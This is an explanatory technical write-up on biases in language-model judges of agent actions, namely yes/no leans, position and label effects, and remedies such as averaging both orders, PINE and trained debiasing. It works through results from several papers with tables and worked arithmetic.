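A yes/no question about a single action has no first option to favour, but a judge can still answer "yes" or "no" too often. Two measures that help detect this are precision, the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of optimal actions to which the judge says "yes".

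Suppose 25 of 100 actions are optimal, and the judge answers "yes" for 10, of which 6 are optimal. Its precision is 6/10, or 0.60, and its recall is 6/25, or 0.24. F1, a common summary of the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.34. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

The table gives precision and then recall for each judge in Li and Zhong's test of binary feedback.

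| Environment | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ 32B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 1.00 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.42 | 1.00 / 0.79 |
| Door Key | 0.47 / 0.07 | 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Four Rooms | 0.37 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.76 |
| Robomimic | 0.52 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| ALFWorld | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.63 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.15 |
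| HierarchyCraft | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.37 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.67 |

Li and Zhong conclude that non-reasoning models are strongly biased towards calling actions non-optimal. A quick check is to divide recall by precision, which gives the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of optimal actions. A ratio below 1 indicates a bias towards "no", and one above 1 a bias towards "yes". In the example of 100 actions, the ratio is 0.24/0.60 = 0.4, because the judge answered "yes" 10 times and 25 actions were optimal.

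Llama 8B fits Li and Zhong's description. Its ratio of "yes" answers to optimal actions is below 1 in every environment, and in Door Key it answered "yes" only about 15 times for every 100 optimal actions. Llama 70B does not fit the description, because it answered "yes" about 1.8 times as often as it should have in HierarchyCraft and about 1.2 times as often in Door Key. Llama 8B, the smallest model, was the only one that leaned towards "no" in Door Key, Four Rooms and HierarchyCraft.

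In ALFWorld, by contrast, every judge leaned heavily towards "no", including the reasoning models. R1 approved only 15% of the optimal actions, about half as many as Llama 70B. In Robomimic, QwQ and R1 never approved an optimal action, though one of the printed robot prompts has reversed coordinates, which is a reason to give this result little weight. Li and Zhong's claim that reasoning models show less class bias holds for the grid games but not for ALFWorld.

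The ALFWorld figures are better evidence than the Cliff Walking row because they are consistent with one another. The Cliff Walking row seems to show a lean towards "no" most clearly, since every approval was correct and the models still rejected between 21% and 72% of the optimal moves. R1's rejection of the move down from (0, 4) is one such error. But the numbers in this row can't all be right. With perfect precision, Llama 70B's recall of 0.33 implies an F1 of 0.50, but Li and Zhong report 0.88. They also report that QwQ had a recall of 0.42 and an accuracy of 1.00 on the same 148 questions, which is impossible because a single error would have lowered the accuracy to 0.99. Perhaps some cells are in the wrong place, or the figures come from different runs.

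### What a judge scores by always saying "no"

The ALFWorld judges had accuracies between 0.74 and 0.77 on these yes/no questions. Those accuracies are less impressive given how many of the actions were optimal, a number that Li and Zhong don't report but that can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall.

The share of actions that were optimal, p, can be estimated from R1's recall, precision and accuracy. R1's recall was 0.15, so it correctly approved 0.15p and missed 0.85p. Its precision was 0.66, which means 34 false approvals for every 66 correct ones and adds errors of about 0.08p. The errors total about 0.93p. R1's accuracy was 0.76, so its errors were 0.24 of all answers, and p is about 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.25 for Llama 8B, 0.26 for Llama 70B and 0.25 for QwQ.

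About a quarter of the actions were therefore optimal, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.75.

The next table compares every judge's accuracy with that of this constant answer. In Cliff Walking, the optimal moves can be counted directly, and they make up 59 of the 148. The other baselines are estimates made with the method used for ALFWorld.

| Environment | Always "no" | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ 32B | DeepSeek R1 |
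|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Door Key | about 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Four Rooms | about 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Robomimic | about 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| ALFWorld | about 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HierarchyCraft | about 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Llama 8B never beats always answering "no" by more than about a point. Its 0.81 in HierarchyCraft is one of its best scores in the experiment, but always answering "no" scores higher. R1 does clearly better than this baseline in all three grid games but barely better in HierarchyCraft. Binary feedback looks easy in Li and Zhong's results in large part because always answering "no" already scores well.

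The estimate for ALFWorld is odd because a typical state offers about 27 actions, and six or seven of them are unlikely to be equally good. Either ties are very common or the sample of 1,000 questions overrepresents optimal actions. Common ties would also help explain why Llama 70B did better at naming an optimal action than at comparing two actions.

F1 was meant to account for the imbalance between good and bad actions, and it does give a low score to judges that say "no" to everything. But a judge that always said "yes" in ALFWorld would have a precision of about 0.25 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.40. All four models scored lower, between 0.18 and 0.37.

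Balanced accuracy avoids both problems. It averages the share of good cases that the judge approves and the share of bad cases that it rejects, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. By the figures derived above, the ALFWorld judges had balanced accuracies between 0.55 and 0.59, with Llama 70B the highest.

### Is it wrong to say "no" so often?

Because most actions are bad, a judge that can barely tell good actions from bad will be right most often if it usually says "no". In ALFWorld, R1 approved 15% of the optimal actions and, by the same arithmetic, about 3% of the others, so its d′ was about 0.9. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the best possible threshold would have given R1 an accuracy of about 0.77, and it scored 0.76.

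Moving the threshold to the midpoint would have raised R1's recall from 0.15 to about 0.67. But R1 would also have approved a third of the bad actions, so accuracy would have dropped to about 0.67 and precision to about 0.4. Whether that is better depends on what the labels are for. Someone who wants an agent to imitate only approved actions needs high precision and can lose some good examples, as long as enough are left.

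In its yes/no answers, Llama 8B approved only about 40 of the 1,000 ALFWorld actions, but about two thirds of those were optimal, compared with the quarter expected from random approvals. So the model had some information about which actions were good, and its d′ of zero on pairs means only that it didn't use that information when choosing between two options. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between what a probe could read from a model's activations and the moves the model made.

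### Caution, or a preference for the word

The ALFWorld results can't separate a preference for "no" from correct judgement, because "no" was the right answer to most questions. Dong and colleagues built a test in which exactly half of the correct answers are "yes". Each question describes a physical situation, sets the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice. A humidifier is right for a very dry room and wrong for a dangerously wet one, while the reverse is true of an industrial dehumidifier. A model needs the same knowledge of the tools for both rooms, so only the room's state changes the answer.

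A rule computes each action's gain, which is how much the action reduces the distance from normal. A very dry room is 2 units below normal. The humidifier adds 2, so the distance falls from 2 to 0, a gain of 2. The dehumidifier removes 3, so the distance grows from 2 to 5, a gain of −3. The correct answer is "yes" when the gain is above zero. A curve is then fitted to how often a model says "yes" at each gain. The steepness of the curve is the model's sensitivity, and the gain at which it crosses 50% is the criterion.

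Of the 21 models run without extended reasoning whose criterion could be estimated reliably, 18 leaned towards "no". The median model approved helpful actions only about half the time. Size did not determine the lean, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of zero, one leaning towards "no" and the other towards "yes".

Llama 3.1 8B again showed almost no sensitivity. Its curve had a steepness of 0.10, compared with 0.65 for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and it was right on 55% of the questions. In this test, however, it leaned towards "yes". Its scores imply that it approved about 61% of the helpful actions and 51% of the rest, whereas it had approved only about 4% of the actions in ALFWorld. Dong and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, while Li and Zhong let the judge reason first, which may explain some of the difference.

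Models also responded to the direction of an action's effect but not its size. They approved actions with a gain of exactly zero, where the tool overshoots and leaves the state no better, about as often as actions that helped. All the zero-gain questions in the main test were slight overshoots, so this result may be specific to overshoots. Still, a judge with this weakness would have trouble telling the best action from an acceptable one, as Li and Zhong's question requires.

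Dong and colleagues reversed the question to find out whether a model was cautious about acting or preferred the word "no". In one version they asked "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the action is fine. A cautious model should answer "yes" more often to this version, while a model that prefers the word should keep answering "no". For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, a preference for the word explained nearly all of the lean towards "no". The other twelve of the 16 models in this comparison were still cautious after that preference was subtracted.

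Li and Zhong did not reverse their question, so their results don't show which kind of bias they measured. A simple check would be to ask whether an action is the best one available, then whether any other available action is better. A judge that answers "no" to both questions contradicts itself.

### Judges that approve too much

Other judges of agents have the opposite fault. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide whether about 1,300 complete attempts at web and desktop tasks had succeeded. The judges saw screenshots and the agent's actions. The researchers corrected some of the benchmarks' checking scripts, then scored the judges against the scripts' results. Agents had succeeded in 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks.

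Every model approved most of the successes but also many failures. The table shows results for four of the models, along with the effect of a remedy described below.

| Judge | Successes approved | Failures caught | Successes approved, with remedy | Failures caught, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
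| GPT-5, with thinking | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

A judge that caught a third of the failures would be poor at filtering out bad training data, however many successes it recognised. The judges often wrote reasoning that justified a flawed attempt. For example, an agent told to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind bought the first search result without sorting by price, and a judge approved it.

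A judge that reasoned step by step caught 47% of the failed web attempts when it could answer success, partial success or failure, but 36% when it could answer only success or failure. The yes/no format seems to have pushed doubtful cases into "yes". Reasoning models did better but still leaned towards "yes". Taking a majority vote over several answers barely helped, because a single answer was already wrong about half the time on failed web attempts.

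Andrade and colleagues' remedy has two steps. The model first sees the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then reads the whole attempt and judges it. With "success" as the answer of interest, the signal-detection formulas give GPT-4.1 Mini a c of −1.0 without this method and −0.5 with it, while d′ rises from 1.5 to 1.8. The method thus makes the judge stricter and also somewhat better at telling success from failure.

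The contrast with ALFWorld may arise because the questions set different standards. An action is not "the best" if the agent overlooked even one better alternative, so a judge with any doubt has a reason to say "no". When the question is whether the agent succeeded, a long record of plausible steps gives the judge many reasons to say "yes". False approvals also fell when Li and Zhong changed their question from "good or bad" to "the best", which is consistent with this explanation.

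However, Li and Zhong give no counts for that comparison. It would also help to know how many optimal actions the judge rejected under each wording, because a stricter question can reduce false approvals simply by making the judge approve fewer actions overall. The stricter wording could explain the low recall in ALFWorld.

The standard can't be the whole explanation, because different models lean in different directions on the same question. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 attempts at smartphone tasks for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, and human annotators marked 53% of them successful. They then looked at the attempts that at least four out of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, 30 of these 48 attempts were successes that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges had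 approved.

The judges also made mistakes for different reasons. GPT-5-mini often relied too much on the final screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. The Qwen judges tended to overlook a condition, such as a request for the "nearest" car park, or to accept a task that was only partly done. In these cases the judges failed to notice evidence, so their lean towards one answer is not purely a habit, and a stricter threshold would not make them notice a condition they had missed.

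Accuracy hides such differences. On one subset of the phone tasks, GPT-5.2 and the Qwen model both had an accuracy of 88.8%. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% but a recall of 75.6%, so it rejected about a quarter of the successes. The Qwen model had a recall of 93.6% but a precision of 80.2%, so about a fifth of its approvals were wrong.

### Adjusting the threshold

If a judge has reasonable sensitivity but a bad threshold, the designer can move the threshold. Dong and colleagues did this by adding a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activations. Adjusting five models towards acting made balanced accuracy worse in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, because some of the models were already too permissive. When they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the adjustment, only one combination got worse. On benchmarks with a fixed answer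 word, adding a constant to the model's score for that word worked about as well.

So a few dozen questions with known answers may be enough to correct a yes/no lean. Someone building a judge for ALFWorld could compute the optimal actions in a few states, check how often the judge answers "yes" to them, and adjust for the lean. As the figures for R1 show, this correction can't give the judge an ability it lacks.

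Voting among different judging methods gives similar control without access to the model's internals. Wang and colleagues combined six methods that all used GPT-5-mini. Accepting an attempt when at least three methods approved gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% and cut recall to 67.4%.

Temperature, the setting that determines how random a model's answers are, is a less suitable control. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that raising it changed sensitivity as well as the criterion, using three models and 168,000 trials on factual questions. Temperature affects which answer the model gives as well as how confident it is.

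### Why comparing two actions removes one lean and adds another

In a simple model, a judge gives each action an internal score, u, and answers "yes" when the score is above a threshold, t. If t is too high, the judge rejects good actions, and if it is too low, the judge approves bad ones. To compare two actions, the judge only has to check whether u(a1) is greater than u(a2), which doesn't involve the threshold. Preference feedback therefore has the advantage that a judge that is much too strict about single actions can still compare them correctly.

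If a judge adds a bonus b to the score of whichever action the prompt lists first, it chooses a1 over a2 whenever u(a1) + b is greater than u(a2). Reversing the order gives the bonus to a2 instead. The judge therefore gives the same verdict in both orders only if the two scores differ by more than b. For a judge like Llama 8B, b is large compared with most of the differences between scores.

This picture is too simple in at least one way, because it assumes that the judge uses the same scores for both kinds of question. Llama 8B's few approvals in ALFWorld carried information that its comparisons lacked, which suggests that it used different scores for the two.

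A third choice, if the designer can see the model's probabilities, is to ask the yes/no question about each action separately and compare the probabilities of "yes". A model that answers "yes" too readily may do so for both actions and still give the better one a higher probability. The comparison doesn't depend on the model's threshold for answering "yes", and neither action comes first. Dong and colleagues found that shifting the models' thresholds barely changed how well the models ranked cases. The drawback is that the two actions never appear in the same prompt.

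## Why does the order of the options change the answer, and can the effect be removed?

A language model processes the first option before the second, so reversing the options changes the calculation even though the question is the same. A designer can cancel most of the resulting bias by asking in both orders and combining the answers, which doubles the number of model calls. Even without this bias, the model can still choose the slower action.

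### How attention treats the two options

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. It updates these numbers in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token take in information from other tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. Models that write text use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

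In the kitchen question, the model therefore builds its description of "go to countertop 2" without any information about the alternative, "close fridge 1", whereas its description of "close fridge 1" includes information about the countertop. The verdict comes after both options and can draw on them, but by then the model has treated them differently.

The advantage of early tokens grows with each layer. Suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's content comes equally from all three. The second layer mixes the three equally again, but the first token now accounts for half of the second token's content and a third of the third token's. This raises the first token's share of the third token's content to 61%, and another layer raises it to 79%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the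 Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a simplified transformer this share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the tokens mean.

Their proof covers networks that consist only of attention, and real models have other parts. Also, the first token of a judge's prompt belongs to the instructions, not to the first option. The theorem gives a reason to expect some advantage for the earlier option, but no estimate of its size.

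Position encodings, which represent how far apart two tokens are, instead favour the later option. One simple scheme subtracts a fixed amount m from the attention score for each token of distance, and the attention weight is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose m is 0.05 and the two options are 30 and 10 tokens before the verdict. If they are equally relevant, the second gets e^(1.5 − 0.5), or about 2.7, times the weight of the first. Rotary encoding, the most popular scheme, rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position, and it also tends to favour nearby tokens.

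Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that causal attention and position encodings are the only parts of a transformer that depend on position. These parts explain how order can affect the answer, but not which option benefits. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, Qwen 1.5 4B was right 30% of the time when the better answer came first and 77% when it came second. The 110B model from the same family had the opposite bias, scoring 87% and 76%. Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal in Google's PaLM 2. Among cases where a model chose the same position in both orders, the largest version chose the first position 94% of the time, while the smallest chose the second 99% of the time.

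Larger models usually have more layers, so both reversals fit the theory that depth favours early tokens. The two Llama models in ALFWorld don't fit it, since the smaller one leaned more strongly towards the first option. Training probably explains some of the difference. A model can learn from its training text that answers in a certain position are more often right, although there is little direct evidence of this for judges.

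The position of the source text in the prompt also affects which option a judge favours. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four judges to compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. The summaries were all cut to about the same relative length. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judges favoured the summary next to the article, though in one of the seven by only one percentage point. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was listed first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever was listed second on 1%. When the article came after them, it chose the first in both orders on 7% of pairs and the second on 26%.

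Agent prompts usually describe the state before listing the two actions, so a preference for the option nearer the description would favour the first. Llama 8B's preference for the first action in ALFWorld is consistent with this, but one case is weak evidence. A designer could test the explanation by moving the description to the end.

### A preference for the label

A judge that answers "FIRST" too often may favour the option in first place or the word "FIRST" itself. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a preference for the word token-level bias. For example, the letter "A" might be more common in English text than "D", so a model would give it a higher probability before considering the question. When the researchers moved the correct answer through all four places in a set of multiple-choice questions, some models avoided D. The test could not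 show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last place, because D was always the last option.

Distinguishing a preference for a label from a preference for a position requires changing the labels without moving the options. A prompt could list "right" above "up" and label them A and B, then swap the labels. A judge that prefers the letter A will switch from "right" to "up", while one that prefers the top line will still choose "right". This test can't work with "FIRST" and "SECOND" because those words describe positions. Asking the judge to reply with the name of the action avoids the labels.

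*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) concluded that such biases came mainly from the options' labels and that the effect of position was less regular. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated one of the experiments behind that conclusion, but the results varied too much between models to rule out an effect of position. Replacing the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order also failed to solve the problem, because the bias changed unpredictably. Both papers used multiple-choice questions, and the balance between label and position effects may be different for a judge comparing two actions.

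The 2023 paper also proposes a correction called PriDe, which estimates a model's initial preference for each label and removes it from the answer probabilities. If a designer asks in both orders, it matters little whether the bias comes from the label or the position, because swapping the actions gives both advantages to the other action and the biases cancel.

### When the two options are close

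Positional bias changes the verdict only when the judge finds little difference between the actions. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested this on texts that people had already rated, including school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. Six judges compared 200 of these passages in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same passage both times on 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in the teachers' ratings and on 96% of the quarter furthest apart. For Gemma 3 4B, a much weaker judge, the figures were 9% and 46%. A judge can therefore find two passages too close to choose between consistently even when teachers rated them far apart.

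Zarei and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because the pairs on which their judges flipped were hardly more alike than the others. Flipped pairs averaged 0.876 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, and consistent pairs averaged 0.868. But texts with similar content can differ in quality, and the researchers had no human ratings of quality. All their summaries were also very alike, so a difference between flipped and consistent pairs would have been hard to detect. The researchers suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better.

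Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm when the goal is to rank texts. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each text has a strength θ and text i beats text j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θi − θj))). If the strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger text should win 52% of the time, so a loss is unsurprising. If they differ by 3, it should win 95% of the time, so a loss is strong evidence of a mistake. Across the six judges and two collections, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with 0.25 for consistency on close pairs.

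Similarly, a wrong choice between two close actions does the agent little harm. However, Brocai and Becker note that their argument matters less when answers are objectively right or wrong and the options are well separated. In Li and Zhong's scored pairs, one action is always better, so a flip means the judge missed a real difference.

Testing judges on identical answers can understate their positional bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges 50 pairs of identical answers, found almost no preference for either position, and concluded that positional bias is now negligible. But the judges could answer "tie", which is easier when two answers are identical than when they are different but equally good. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong effect in one recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This judge's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. On 794 of them it chose the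 answer shown second both times, and on one it chose the answer shown first both times.

### Predicting a flip from one order

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tried to predict whether reversing the order would flip a judge's verdict, without asking the question twice. They used 534 pairs from JudgeBench, another collection in which the better answer is known, and four small judges, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama 3.1 8B. The judges flipped on 32% to 50% of the pairs. In a check on 100 pairs, reversing the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, while repeating the question in the same order changed none, so random variation doesn't explain the flips.

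In the original order, the judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the options did not change their verdict, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. When a judge's verdict flips, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the judge's accuracies on those pairs in the two orders add up to 100%. Each must be near 50% unless the better answer appears more often in one position. Accuracy on the pairs that did not flip is more informative about the judges, since even their stable verdicts were wrong on 31% to 40% of pairs.

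The researchers recorded each judge's internal activations just before it gave its verdict in the original order. They then trained a linear probe on these activations to estimate the risk of a flip, as Luo and colleagues did for grid moves. Given one pair that flipped and one that did not, the probe gave the flipped pair the higher risk 62% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 85% for Qwen3 8B, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor based on the judge's stated confidence, its scores for the two labels, the lengths of the answers and its first verdict did so 51% and 78% of the time. The probes also worked on a second collection, MT-Bench, without retraining.

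A designer could use such a probe to decide which pairs need a second call, though Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many calls this would save. The probe requires the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide. For Llama 3.1 8B, the prediction is so weak that asking about every pair twice would be safer.

### Random order and averaging

The simplest remedy is to choose the order at random for each pair. This needs no extra computation and keeps the labels as a whole from being biased toward whichever option a program always lists first, but it does not make any single label more reliable. Qwen 1.5 4B, which scored 30% and 77% in the two orders, scored 53% on RewardBench when the order was random.

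A designer can ask in both orders and combine the two answers. Lee and colleagues recorded the probabilities the model gave the labels "1" and "2", repeated this with the order reversed, and averaged the two results for each candidate. They trained their reward model on the averaged probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, so an uncertain comparison did not count as a definite win.

The table applies this method to three imaginary judges comparing "right" with "up" at position (1, 5) in Cliff Walking, where "right" is correct. The probability of "right" is the probability of "FIRST" when "right" is listed first, and 1 minus the probability of "FIRST" when "right" is listed second.

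| Judge | P("FIRST"), right listed first | P("FIRST"), up listed first | Average probability of "right" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.55 | (0.85 + 0.45)/2 = 0.65 | Correct |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0.80 + 0.20)/2 = 0.50 | Tie |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | (0.60 + 0.10)/2 = 0.35 | Wrong |

All three judges answer "FIRST" in both orders, but the probabilities show differences between them. A favors "right", though its bias toward the first option hides this when "up" comes first. B favors neither action. C favors "up", which is the wrong action, so removing its bias only makes the mistake clearer.

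If coming first gives either option the same bonus, averaging the probabilities from both orders always recovers the judge's underlying preference. Let d be the strength of that preference for "right" and b the bonus. The probability of "right" is σ(d + b) when it comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second. Because σ(d − b) = 1 − σ(b − d), the average is above one half exactly when d + b > b − d, that is, when d > 0. The size of b doesn't affect this result, though it would matter if the designer compared only the verdicts.

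The assumption can fail because the bonus may differ from pair to pair. Also, when a judge writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may already determine the verdict before the judge reaches the label. The label probabilities will then be close to 0 or 1, and if the two orders produce opposite verdicts, averaging them will give nearly a tie. This would limit the method with prompts like Li and Zhong's.

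Averaging improved accuracy only slightly in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison on RewardBench, from 64.8% in random order to 65.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 60.9% to 61.3% for Qwen 1.5 7B. Neither model strongly favored one position overall on this benchmark, so there was little bias to correct.

With enough comparisons, a researcher can estimate how much the order of the answers affects a judge's preference. *DIAL* (2026) adds display order to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the preference depends on the strengths of the two answers and on which came first. *BayesJudge* estimates the effect separately for each judge, with estimates of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative number means a lean towards the second answer. These estimates differ so much that a correction fitted to one judge would be wrong for another.

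### Ties and discarded pairs

Designers who can see only the verdicts usually accept a preference if the verdicts from both orders agree, and otherwise record a tie or drop the pair. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, counts a win for a system only if GPT-5.1 picks it in both orders.

Soumik found that recording ties raised the judges' agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, recording ties lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik attributes this drop to the rule discarding correct verdicts.

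Recording a tie when the judge flips discards about as many wrong answers as right ones. A judge that flips is right in one of the two orders, so a single call would get about half of these pairs right. LLMBar has no ties among its correct answers, so recording a tie gets none of them right. A judge that flips on 22% of pairs will therefore lose about 11 points for this reason alone, and Li and Zhong's scored pairs would produce the same loss. The lower score doesn't mean that the remaining labels are worse.

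Labels should be more accurate if only the pairs on which the judge gives the same answer in both orders are kept. A judge in the middle of Shaik and colleagues' ranges changes its answer on 40% of pairs when the options are swapped. It is right on 49% of those pairs and 65% of the others, so dropping the pairs that flip raises the accuracy of its labels from about 59% to 65%. This requires two calls for every pair and discards 40% of the labels, many of them probably for close decisions.

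Another approach is to let the judge answer that the options are equal. Zarei and colleagues found that adding this answer to their basic prompt made the judges less consistent in six of eight settings, because they often chose "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", yet in the setting where the article came first, the share of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order rose from 53% to 70%.

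The results were better when the judge compared the summaries on one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis of them first. Adding both the analysis and the "Equal" option to the same prompt reduced disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges answered "Equal" both times in more than half of the comparisons, and named the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. That may be the right response for summaries of similar quality, but when one action is faster, a judge that always answers "Equal" is consistent without identifying the faster action.

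### Making the model ignore the order

PINE, the method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the attention so that neither option comes first. Each option's tokens can attend to the other option, and the word order within each option stays the same. When the model updates an option's tokens, PINE treats that option as the last in the prompt. For the tokens that follow both options, including the verdict, it measures each option's relevance without position encodings and treats the more relevant one as nearer. None of these steps uses the original order of the options, so swapping them cannot change the output.

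PINE works without training but requires access to the model's internals. In the researchers' tests it took about twice as long as a normal call, so it saved no time compared with asking twice.

In the reported tests, PINE raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench for all nine models, by between 0.8 and 11.7 percentage points. Llama 3 70B rose from 78.9% to 87.6%, passing GPT-4o on that part. Across all of RewardBench, the gains were mostly one or two points, and Qwen 1.5 72B got slightly worse.

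PINE's reported gains on reasoning are probably too high, because the baseline looks wrong. Each model's accuracy in random order should be close to the average of its accuracies with the better answer first and second. For Llama 3 8B, those are 80.3% and 66.0%, which average about 73%, but the reported random-order accuracy is 65.3%. PINE scored 73.4%, so its gain of 8.1 points almost disappears if the baseline should have been 73%. Four of the nine models have a random-order score below, or almost equal to, the lower of their two fixed-order scores, which is unlikely to be chance. Measured against the averages, PINE's mean gain on reasoning falls from 7.1 points to about 3.6, and Qwen 1.5 72B loses nearly 7 points.

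Later work has mostly left the attention alone. *DIAL* divides existing remedies into those that correct individual verdicts and those that train the judge.

### Training the judge on both orders

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a judge in three stages. The first taught it to follow written criteria. In the second, they changed features that should not matter, such as the order, length or formatting of the answers, and trained the judge to prefer an unbiased judgement over a biased one. The third rewarded it for reaching the same conclusion whether it scored answers separately or compared them.

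Adding the second stage raised the judge's agreement with the reference answers from 75.7% to 76.8% on one test set, and by 1.2 and 3.4 points on two others. These modest gains can't be attributed to the handling of order alone, because the same stage also dealt with length and formatting. Agreement with a reference also doesn't measure how often the trained judge still changes its choice when the options are reordered.

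*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a more direct method from Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), which rewards a judge for giving the same correct verdict in both orders. Correctness matters because a judge rewarded only for consistency could earn the reward by always choosing the action that comes first alphabetically.

None of these ways of removing the order effect can supply task knowledge that the judge lacks. Llama 8B, for example, would still be guessing in ALFWorld. Training on correct verdicts may teach a judge something about the task, but that knowledge comes from the verdicts, which someone has to work out first.

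## Do reasoning models judge better?

Reasoning models usually judge better, but the size of the advantage depends on the question. In Li and Zhong's grid and text games, the reasoning model R1 picked the faster action more often than either Llama model. In experiments that switch reasoning on and off within one model, reasoning gives a similar advantage on questions with a checkable answer. When the choice is mainly a matter of taste, a reasoning model can still change its answer when the options are reordered, and asking a small model to write out its reasoning can increase the effect of order.

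### What the action pairs can show

R1's lead is evidence about models trained to reason, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning itself. Li and Zhong told all four text models to think step by step, so the Llama models also wrote out some reasoning before they answered. R1 and QwQ were trained to reason at length, but they also differ from the Llama models in maker and training data, and R1 is many times larger than Llama 70B.

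QwQ is the more informative case because it beats Llama 70B with fewer than half as many parameters. It leads by 14 points in Cliff Walking and Door Key and by 11 in ALFWorld. Size can't explain that lead, though different training data could.

Reasoning did little to help the judges that saw images. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only reasoning model among the four, was about level with Qwen 72B in Door Key and came last on the robot arm task. Reasoning probably doesn't help much when the model has misread the image.

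A cleaner test would run one model on the same action pairs with its reasoning on and then off. Another would compare R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family. Li and Zhong ran neither test, and they checked for positional bias only in the Llama models.

### Examples, guiding questions, rules and history

Li and Zhong also varied what the prompt contained. It could include worked examples, which were other situations with the correct answers. It could also include "Thinking Guides", which were questions about intermediate points for the judge to work through first, such as what is in its inventory. Other possible additions were a history of what the agent had already seen and done, and rules describing what the actions do, either for the whole game or only for the actions that are legal in the current state.

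The table gives the share of correct preferences in two of the games.

| Game and prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ 32B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking, standard prompt | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| with worked examples | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| with guiding questions | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HierarchyCraft, standard prompt | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
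| with worked examples | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
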